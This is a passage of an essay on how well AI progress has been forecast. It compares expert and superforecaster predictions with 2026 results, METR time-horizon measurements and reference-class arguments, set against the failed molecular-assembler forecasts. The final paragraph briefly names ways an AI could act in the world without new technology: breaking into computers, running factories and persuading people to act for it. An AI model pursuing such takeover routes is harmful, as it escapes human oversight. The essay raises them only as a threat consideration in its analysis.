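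The Forecasting Research Institute later reported that the experts had given chances of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results AI achieved, while the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The experts had also put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

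The same few models produced all three test results, so the three missed forecasts reflect one mistake about how fast models would improve. If the results had been independent, all three would be expected together about once in 740 tournaments by the superforecasters' odds, and about once in 43 by the experts' odds.

Since June 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, which suggests they answered with care.

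Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sat on the panel and later compared its forecasts, and others, with 18 months of results. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. By his account, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

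| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
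| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

The revenue figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. Todd's median forecast for revenue, $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. He had argued publicly in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so the conclusion suits him, but the results come from other people's measurements and he includes his own missed forecasts.

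Todd gives two reasons for those misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, even though going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Suppose the odds that a model solves a typical problem double every few months. A model that starts at 2% will reach about 40% after five doublings and 95% after ten. Someone who saw the first doubling and added two points each time would expect 12% after five doublings and 22% after ten.

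The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He reports that AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November. The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late, which makes it as wrong as the forecasts of the assembler, but in the opposite direction.

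At least one well-known forecast was too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, described AI taking over programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would come at the end of 2028. The scenario's revenue forecast, however, was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

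Both men have written for LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, so *AI 2027* is about the closest thing to a recent, checkable forecast by the successors of the 1990s circle. So far, it has been more accurate than the superforecasters' predictions.

### Why AI progress could be forecast

Much of the progress came from something companies could buy, which was more computation. Its effect was regular enough to measure in advance:

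1. A language model trains by guessing the next word in a very large amount of text. Its average error on text it hasn't seen is its "loss".
2. Researchers train a series of small models and plot the loss of each against the computation it used.
3. The points lie close to a smooth curve, and the researchers extend the curve to a model they have not built.
4. The company trains the large model and checks its loss against the curve.

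In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted the relation

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable connections in the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of language that no model could predict, and A and B are constants. Doubling N shrinks the second term by 21%, and doubling D shrinks the third by 18%.

The researchers concluded that the large models of the day had too many connections for the amount of text they had trained on. So they built a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's largest and trained it on more than four times as much text, using the same amount of computation. The smaller model did better than the larger one. A year later OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

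The curve can't be used to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so nobody could have used it to predict the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters had to estimate skill from loss by extending trends in test scores, and most of them went wrong at that step.

Companies could keep moving along the curve because each generation of models was useful enough to sell. Sales helped pay for the next generation and persuaded investors to cover the rest. Nobody wanted to buy the crude tools that might have led to an assembler.

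Quick feedback also helped, because a computer can immediately test a program or check many mathematical answers. This lets companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, credits this method with much of the progress in programming and mathematics. The method works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

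### The length of tasks AI can complete

The most widely used trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the human time. An agent's 50% "time horizon" is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

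From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. An analysis from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimates that it now grows about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computation, leaving less room to increase that share. A company that devotes 1% of its computation to reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but one that already devotes half can only double it.

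Even people close to these measurements have underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for the next one. After seven weeks, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

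The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and the model could solve 14 of them at least sometimes. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At the stricter standard of 80% success, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in the spring of 2026.

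Two statistical studies tested METR's estimates of AI time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates of how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend is good evidence that models are improving quickly, but much weaker evidence about when they will be able to do a month's work.

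In November METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that progress on some abilities was still exponential, but that models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. For example, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

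Data from inside the AI companies suggest an even wider gap between tests and ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used models' scores on other tests to estimate that the best model had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale by September 2026. That was 133 times the figure for real research tasks at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure at Google (about 9 minutes).

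Unreliability may explain much of this gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff give them. So an agent may have nearly an even chance of finishing a three-hour job and still fail at about one in five twelve-minute jobs. The comparison is also slightly biased against the models, because METR chooses tasks with clear instructions that a person can finish, while some of the tasks researchers hand over may be vague or impossible.

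### From tests to paid work

By December 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and, by Todd's account, solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. Cotra lists software that would have taken a person weeks or months to write and that AI agents wrote largely by themselves, including a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run.

In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on time. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

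None of this yet amounts to doing a whole job to a professional standard. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average in October 2026. By November the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached about 82%. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings.

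Results on freelance work are similar. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real projects in architecture, animation, data analysis and other fields, and human judges compare their work with a paid professional's. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2. That is about six times the earlier figure, but Fable 5's work still fell short of the professional's on about five projects in six.

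### Confident forecasts that failed

Some forecasts about AI were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve prominent ones. By August five had come due, and it marked four of those as missed. The original wording makes some of them look worse than others:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better within five years. He added that it might take ten.
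- Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year.
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months.

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss. At the end of 2025, the best model METR had measured still failed about half the time at software tasks that take a person five hours. Altman's forecast is hard to score because he said only "may". Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, and the answer would be very different for an AI company than for a bank. If he meant code in general, he was wrong about the date, though Todd's rule for company leaders would have moved that date to as late as September 2026.

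Ten years have passed since Hinton's forecast, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Hinton has conceded the mistake, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026). He was forecasting both how well software would read scans and what hospitals would then do about staff. The second depends on regulation, liability and the parts of the job that don't involve looking at a scan. Kurzweil's predictions had the same weakness, since he did far better on purely technical questions than on those that also depended on what people would do. Hinton was a professor of computer science outside Drexler's circle, so this kind of error was not confined to that circle.

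Four misses out of five is a poor record, but the ledger covers the most prominent predictions, which often get noticed because they are extreme. Confident sceptics have done badly too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the forecasts of a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron described Meta as a dying company that was turning to AI because it no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

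### The dates that remain open

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when a much harder milestone would be reached. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as a commercial AI system outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

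Those dates assume that it happens before 2100, and both groups put the chance of that at 80%. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, rising above 50% only in the late 2050s.

In the same survey, the panel had trouble forecasting the near future. Experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but while the survey was still open, METR added the model that reached 3 hours 6 minutes. That is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but I wouldn't scale the date down by the same proportion, because the milestone requires good work in every occupation, and AI has so far done much better on tests than in actual work.

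The AI Futures Project expects its own milestone far sooner. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their dates for fully automated programming about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 in Kokotajlo's case (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November, they and their colleagues thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

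Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

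The results so far are strong evidence against the idea that AI will go the way of the molecular assembler, with decades of promises and little to sell. Suppose someone in 2022 thought there was a 30% chance that it would. If the test scores and revenue of 2026 had only a 1% chance of occurring in that case and a 20% chance otherwise, that person should have lowered the 30% to about 2%.

The same results are much weaker evidence about when superintelligence will come. Suppose the person was evenly split between expecting it by 2030 and expecting it decades later, and thought progress this fast had a 60% chance on the first view and a 30% chance on the second. Their probability for the early date should then rise from 50% to 67%. It should not rise further because people who expect a long wait can also accept that models will do very well on tests.

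The economic effects are even less certain. Revenue of $100 billion a year is less than a thousandth of the world's output, so AI is already a large industry but not yet transformative in the way the industrial revolution was. No one has been able to score forecasts of what a superintelligence would do, because no superintelligence exists. The forecasts for 2027 depend on AI taking over the research that improves it, including the choice of what to try next, but METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that models designed for them.

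## How far the record should lower an AI forecast

The missed forecasts about assemblers are a reason to trust the same forecasters less about AI. But past misses matter most when there is little other evidence, and some AI forecasts of 2026 have far more direct evidence behind them than others. The record should therefore lower confidence only a little in the forecasts with strong direct evidence, and much more in those without it.

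### The assembler and AI compared

| | Assembler in 1995 | AI in 1995 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working early version | No; researchers could move single atoms but not build with them | Only for narrow tasks, such as chess | Yes; AI writes software and proves theorems |
| Measured trend | No | In computing power, but not in general ability | In models' error, test scores and the length of tasks |
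| Paying customers | No | A few, for products such as speech recognition | Yes; two companies sell about $100 billion a year |
| Fast experimental feedback | No | Partly; tests were quick to run, but computers were too slow for large ones | Yes in programming and mathematics, less so in open-ended research |
| Clear definition of success | Yes; a machine that can build a copy of itself | Disputed; many people proposed the Turing test | Clear for each test, disputed for transformative AI |

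The assembler is a much closer parallel to AI in 1995 than to AI in 2026. In 1995, anyone who expected either technology within thirty years had to argue from what physics or computers would eventually allow, with few intermediate results to check. A critic could reasonably have discounted both forecasts by a similar amount, though the AI forecasters had a trend in computing power, which turned out to matter a great deal.

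The assembler does better than AI only in the last row. A clear definition makes a missed forecast easy to see, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate. People will probably still be arguing about whether transformative AI has arrived well after some of them think it has.

These five features are easy to pick with hindsight, and a technology can have all of them and still disappoint. In 1976 supersonic passenger flight had a working aircraft, decades of rising airliner speeds, paying customers, quick results from test flights and an obvious definition of success. A forecast that most passengers would fly faster than sound by 2000 would still have been wrong, because the aircraft cost too much to run and made too much noise. So the table is a reason to give AI forecasts more weight in 2026 than in 1995, but it doesn't guarantee that the trend will reach the final goal.

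### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two kinds of forecaster. Reliable forecasters are right 70% of the time, and overconfident ones are right 10% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about a forecaster's past thinks the two kinds are equally likely, so they give the next forecast a 40% chance of coming true.

The reader then learns that the forecaster once predicted assemblers by 2015.

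1. Reliable forecasters miss 30% of the time and overconfident ones 90%, so a miss is three times as likely to come from an overconfident forecaster.
2. The chance that this forecaster is reliable falls from 50% to 25%.
3. The chance that the next forecast comes true is now 25% × 70% + 75% × 10%, which is 25%.

One miss has cut the chance that the next forecast comes true from 40% to 25%. If the reader finds six misses and treats them as independent, each one divides the odds that the forecaster is reliable by three, leaving a 1 in 730 chance of reliability. The forecaster is then almost certainly overconfident, and the next forecast has about a 10% chance of coming true.

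But suppose all six forecasts needed the assembler, as the revival of frozen patients did. Say that each comes true 90% of the time if the assembler arrives on schedule, and never if it doesn't. To keep the overall success rates at 70% and 10%, the assembler must arrive on schedule for 78% of reliable forecasters and 11% of overconfident ones. Six misses then almost always mean that the assembler was late, which happens to 22% of reliable forecasters and 89% of overconfident ones. An overconfident forecaster is therefore only four times as likely as a reliable one to miss all six, compared with 729 times if the forecasts were independent. The chance that the forecaster is reliable falls to 20%, and the chance that the next forecast comes true falls to 22%, barely lower than after one miss. This assumes that the next forecast doesn't also need the assembler.

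A reader who counts only misses will also discount the forecast too much. In this example, a reliable forecaster is seven times as likely to succeed as an unreliable one, so one success and one miss raise the chance of reliability from 50% to 70%. Drexler's early argument that engineers could design proteins deserves some credit. Kurzweil's correct prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue in 2019 deserves almost none, because nearly anyone would have got it right.

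Suppose the next forecast is about AI, and the reader considers what AI has already done. If those results are 50 times as likely when the forecast is right as when it is wrong, they multiply the odds that it is right by 50. A reader who started at 25% because of the missed assembler forecast ends at 94%, and one who had never heard of the assembler and started at 40% ends at 97%. The miss therefore lowers the reader's estimate by 15 percentage points before the AI results are considered, but by only three afterwards.

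| Forecaster's past | Chance before looking at AI | With evidence 50 times likelier if the forecast is right | With evidence twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 40% | 97% | 57% |
| One miss | 25% | 94% | 40% |
| Six misses that all needed the assembler | 22% | 93% | 36% |
| Six independent misses | 10% | 85% | 18% |

The column for strong evidence, where even the harshest reading of the forecaster's record barely lowers the forecast's probability, suits a forecast that AI will keep improving at mathematics and programming over the next few years. The last column is closer to a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, because most of what AI has done so far is also consistent with a much longer wait. In that column, a single old miss is enough to lower the probability from above 50% to below it.

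How far a miss should lower the next forecast also depends on how often overconfident forecasters are right. If their forecasts come true 30% of the time instead of 10%, one miss lowers the next forecast only from 50% to 42%. All these results also depend on the starting figures, which in practice have to come from the success rate of some class of past forecasts. People have argued for more than twenty years about which class to use for AI.

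### The dispute over reference classes

An insurer who wants to know whether a fifty-year-old customer will live to eighty can group the customer with smokers, with marathon runners or with people whose parents died young. Each group gives a different answer. Narrowing the group eventually stops helping, because the narrowest group contains only the customer. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that no such group, or reference class, is correct in itself, and that a probability is always relative to some class or condition. On his view, nobody can state the chance of AI by 2030 without saying what it is relative to. He also argued that the problem affects every useful account of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief. People still have to decide which of these probabilities to act on.

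An insurer with a million customers can find out which grouping predicts deaths best. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a paper in the philosophy of science, argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem of choosing a grouping, but that statistical tools can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of transformative AI is an individual case, but there are many forecasts of test scores and company revenues, so people can compare methods on those and see which work.

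Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the Extropians' mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable, and that "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive". He thought people choose their analogies after deciding on the answer. This was a change from January 2001, when he told a reader to rely on the Singularity coming before 2025.

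Hanson proposed collecting past predictions of events that forecasters had called unprecedented, and checking how many happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky called this class obviously biased, and asked why Hanson hadn't chosen all predictions about technology, or all those by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that inside views are so often bad that "even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement".

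Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, gave the trading of rival classes a name, "reference class tennis". He described three ways to classify self-improving AI:

- One writer put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, which the writer said had never come true.
- Hanson put it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought much faster growth than the one before, and from this Hanson estimated that the next economy would double every week or two.
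- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which nothing went on as before.

The first class implies that nothing will happen, the second a worldwide economic boom, and the third a break with all earlier history. Yudkowsky complained that people will know which class was right only after the event. Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the argument by naming a class, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He preferred concepts with a record of use elsewhere to newer ones such as "self-improving".

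Yudkowsky accepts the outside view when each new case is the same kind as the past ones. His example is a student who always plans to finish homework about ten days early but always ends up finishing a day or two before the deadline. When the student promises to finish the next assignment eight days early, we should ignore arguments that this time will be different.

Comparing AI with the assembler fails this test, because a class with only one past technology is just an analogy. But the homework example uses one person's past forecasts, the same kind of evidence Garfinkel used to question Yudkowsky's views on AI. Garfinkel's argument is therefore closer to the kind of outside view Yudkowsky accepts than most of the classes people have proposed for AI. Its main weakness is that it has few cases to draw on. The student has a long series of similar assignments, while Yudkowsky had two important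 forecasts whose dates had passed, on different subjects and partly based on the same mistake.

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021), who later helped write *AI 2027*, complained that people were using "outside view" for almost anything, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, adding time because things usually run late, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all, and thought the rest gained undeserved credibility from the experiments on reference classes. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the exact method instead. A reviewer of the post agreed that people misuse the phrase but didn't think that was a good reason to drop it, since people also misuse "truth".

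The argument from nanotechnology also comes in several of these forms. "These forecasters have been wrong before" is a checkable claim about a record. "I'll double their dates to be safe" is a correction whose size is usually a guess. "Both ideas sound like science fiction" is a reaction to how strange the ideas seem, and it would have applied equally to an AI helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which happened in November 2026.

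### Long-range forecasts in general

Yudkowsky later complained that everyone who uses the outside view "seems to come up with a different reference class and a different answer" (quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*). One response is to try several classes and see how much the answers differ.

The broadest useful reference class is long-range forecasts of every kind. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. It counted a forecast as right if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. A twenty-year forecast could be off by six years and still count as right, compared with three years for a ten-year forecast. The wider margin may be why long forecasts did no worse than shorter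 ones.

About 35% of the forecasts were right, compared with an estimated 21% for random dates. Technology forecasts were right 37% of the time and economic forecasts 18%. Forecasts that extended a measured trend did best among the methods with a reasonable number of cases, at 48%, and those based on expert opinion did worst, at 16%. The 16% figure may not apply to expert forecasts in general, because all the expert forecasts in the main comparison came from one 1964 RAND study.

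In 1995, Drexler predicted the assembler for 2015. Under this rule, he would have been right if it had arrived as late as 2021. Donald Brenner's date of 2025 looks like a miss by one year, but it would stay open until 2034. A forecast also counts as wrong if the event comes much earlier than predicted. The AI researchers who expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 would have been wrong if it had done so before about 2045.

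Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, but this covers only forecasts of events that have happened, because the error in years can't be measured for the rest. Only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had a date for the event. Among the 58 expert forecasts, 19 did, and those events happened on average about six years sooner than the experts had said. The molecular assembler, which hasn't been built, would not be counted in that average. The finding is therefore compatible with the usual view that futurists are too optimistic, since experts can be too cautious about most of the things that arrive and still predict many that never do.

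A more famous set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. If they meant that 90–95 of the innovations would arrive, as Muehlhauser thinks likely, they were about twice as confident as they should have been. Mullins used stricter dates and a different selection of forecasts from the same book, and found 12 of 32 right.

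Three of the four best-rated predictions on the list of 100 were about computers or communications, such as the widespread use of computers in business. Two of the four worst were about human hibernation. AI forecasts may belong with the successes and forecasts about frozen patients with the failures, but anyone who picks the narrower class after seeing the results is playing reference class tennis.

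### Technologies that a serious field is trying to build

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to estimate the chance of artificial general intelligence while using very little information about AI itself. He defined it as a program that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more money. The simplest version of his method goes like this:

1. Start in 1956, when researchers founded the field, and treat each year as an attempt that either succeeds or fails.
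2. Choose a chance of success for the first year, written as 1/X, by looking at how often comparable efforts have succeeded.
3. After n years of failure, lower the chance for the next year to 1/(X + n).

If X is 300, for example, the 65 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 365. The chance of success between 2021 and 2036 is then about 4%. Davidson's central estimate is higher, about 8% by 2036, because he also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years, and both have grown quickly. Other reasonable choices gave him estimates from 1% to 18%.

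The first-year chance matters more than anything else in the calculation. According to Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report, one of the classes he used to set it was "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build". AI fits that description well, but scientists disagreed about whether the assembler was feasible, and hardly anyone outside Zyvex was explicitly trying to build one. If this is the right class for AI, the assembler's failure to arrive is almost no evidence about AI's chances.

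But a forecaster can't always tell in advance which ambitious technologies are feasible, and counting only the ones that turned out to be feasible makes the success rate look better than it was. The assembler would be a useful example in a wider class, "ambitious technologies that some competent people thought feasible".

The classes give very different starting figures: 37% for technology forecasts in general, 16% for expert opinion and 8% for Davidson's estimate. They measure different things, so nobody should average them. But if each is used as the starting chance that an AI forecast is right, evidence that is 50 times more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong raises the figures to about 97%, 90% and 81%. Evidence that is only twice as likely raises them to about 54%, 28% and 15%. The choice of class therefore matters a great deal for a forecast of when superintelligence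 will arrive, and much less for a claim that recent results already strongly support.

### The nanotechnology boom of the 2000s

Recent essays compare AI with the broader nanotechnology boom rather than with the assembler. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, by a writer with a doctorate in the field, describes President Clinton's announcement of the national programme in January 2000. Clinton promised devices that would translate speech as fast as people could talk, and "molecular computers the size of a teardrop" as powerful as the best supercomputers then. In 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology projected a nanotechnology market of more than $1 trillion by 2015.

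These promises held up better than the promise of the assembler. AI now lets phones translate speech almost as people talk. The fastest supercomputer of January 2000 did about 2.4 trillion operations a second. The graphics processor in a good phone, which is made of ordinary silicon, now does about as many at lower precision. Whether the trillion-dollar market arrived depends on whether the full price of a phone counts toward it because the phone's chip has nanoscale parts.

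The essay argues that nanotechnology succeeded while the popular picture of it, tiny machines placing atoms one at a time, failed. Its main successes were quantum dots for television screens, the fatty capsules that carry RNA in vaccines, and smaller transistors. None of them needed such machines, and companies could sell them without using the word "nano". Harper, in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, likewise describes a field that other industries absorbed. Scientific American's *A Big Bet on Nanotechnology Has Paid Off* goes further and credits the national programme with delivering more than it promised. That gives the programme too much credit if it includes transistors, which chipmakers had been shrinking for decades before the programme began.

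Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing?* points to the language of investors. In the mid-2000s the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson called nanotechnology "the next phase of Moore's Law" (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) and compared its importance to the Industrial Revolution's. Sam Altman later made both comparisons for AI. This similarity is a weak reason to lower an AI forecast, because people with something to sell also made grand claims for electricity and the internet, which succeeded. Investors want the technologies they back to succeed, so their enthusiasm is little evidence either way.

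AI has also attracted far more money than nanotechnology. Gizmodo counts about 1,200 nanotechnology start-ups and billions in venture capital, compared with tens of thousands of start-ups and hundreds of billions in AI. The US nanotechnology programme has spent about $45 billion since 2001, by the highest estimate, and could wait decades for results because taxpayers funded it. The essay predicts a violent fall in prices if investors in AI stop believing in its final goal. Such a fall would slow AI because it needs ever more computing power, whereas fading interest in nanobots never slowed research on quantum dots.

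The boom suggests that AI could become as common as the microchip and change most industries without superintelligence ever arriving, and the results of 2026 don't rule this out. The comparison is imperfect, because nanotechnology's commercial successes brought nobody much closer to an assembler. AI's commercial products come from the same general-purpose models that prove theorems and help with AI research, so their sales fund work towards superintelligence.

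### Why the assembler was late, and what that implies for AI

The political, practical and conceptual explanations of the delay have different implications for AI. If the assembler was late mainly because nobody paid for it, that is no reason to expect AI to be late while investors keep funding it. A careful AI forecaster would then make the forecast conditional on continued funding. If the practical difficulties of laboratory work caused the delay, AI is most likely to be delayed where it has to deal with the physical world, as in household robots, drug trials and new chip factories. The robots Moravec predicted were delayed in this way.

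The conceptual explanation would be the most worrying one for a forecast date for AI. The equivalent for AI would be that deep learning is the wrong design for a mind that can do everything, in which case progress would stall however much companies spent. AI's results make this less likely than it seemed in 1995, but the models are weak at open-ended research, where such a limit might show first. It would do less damage to a forecast that didn't assume a particular method.

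The assembler is a harder case from which to judge forecasts of sudden progress, because nobody has built one and tried to improve it. If only money was missing, a well-funded project might have moved very quickly, and the delay is no argument against sudden progress in AI. If practical difficulties caused the delay, it does count against sudden progress, since each problem solved at Zyvex exposed another that took more laboratory time. AI researchers face a similar bottleneck when they wait for experiments on large models to finish. If half the time in a research project goes on thinking and programming and half on waiting for results, an AI that did the first half ten times faster would speed up the whole project by a factor of only 1.8. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the speed, though better choices of experiment or more computers would raise that limit. This bottleneck is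 a reason to lengthen a forecast from months to years, and a weaker reason to think the change won't come.

If the design was wrong, progress could be slow for decades and then speed up once someone found a better one. Neural networks had something like this history before 2012. The conceptual explanation therefore makes it harder to predict when a breakthrough will come, but it doesn't make a sudden one less likely.

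The record should most lower forecasts that AI will quickly transform the physical world by building assemblers. Those forecasts depend on the same machine that people predicted in the 1990s, and nobody has direct evidence that AI can build it. How much AI could help depends on which explanation of the delay is right.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, Drexler now argues that AI has removed obstacles to advanced nanotechnology, but also that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." The first claim deserves some skepticism, because he was also optimistic in 1992. The second is more credible, because it plays down the technology he spent most of his career on. An AI does not need new chemistry to break into computers, run existing factories or persuade people to act for it, so the failure to build an assembler does not make those effects less likely.
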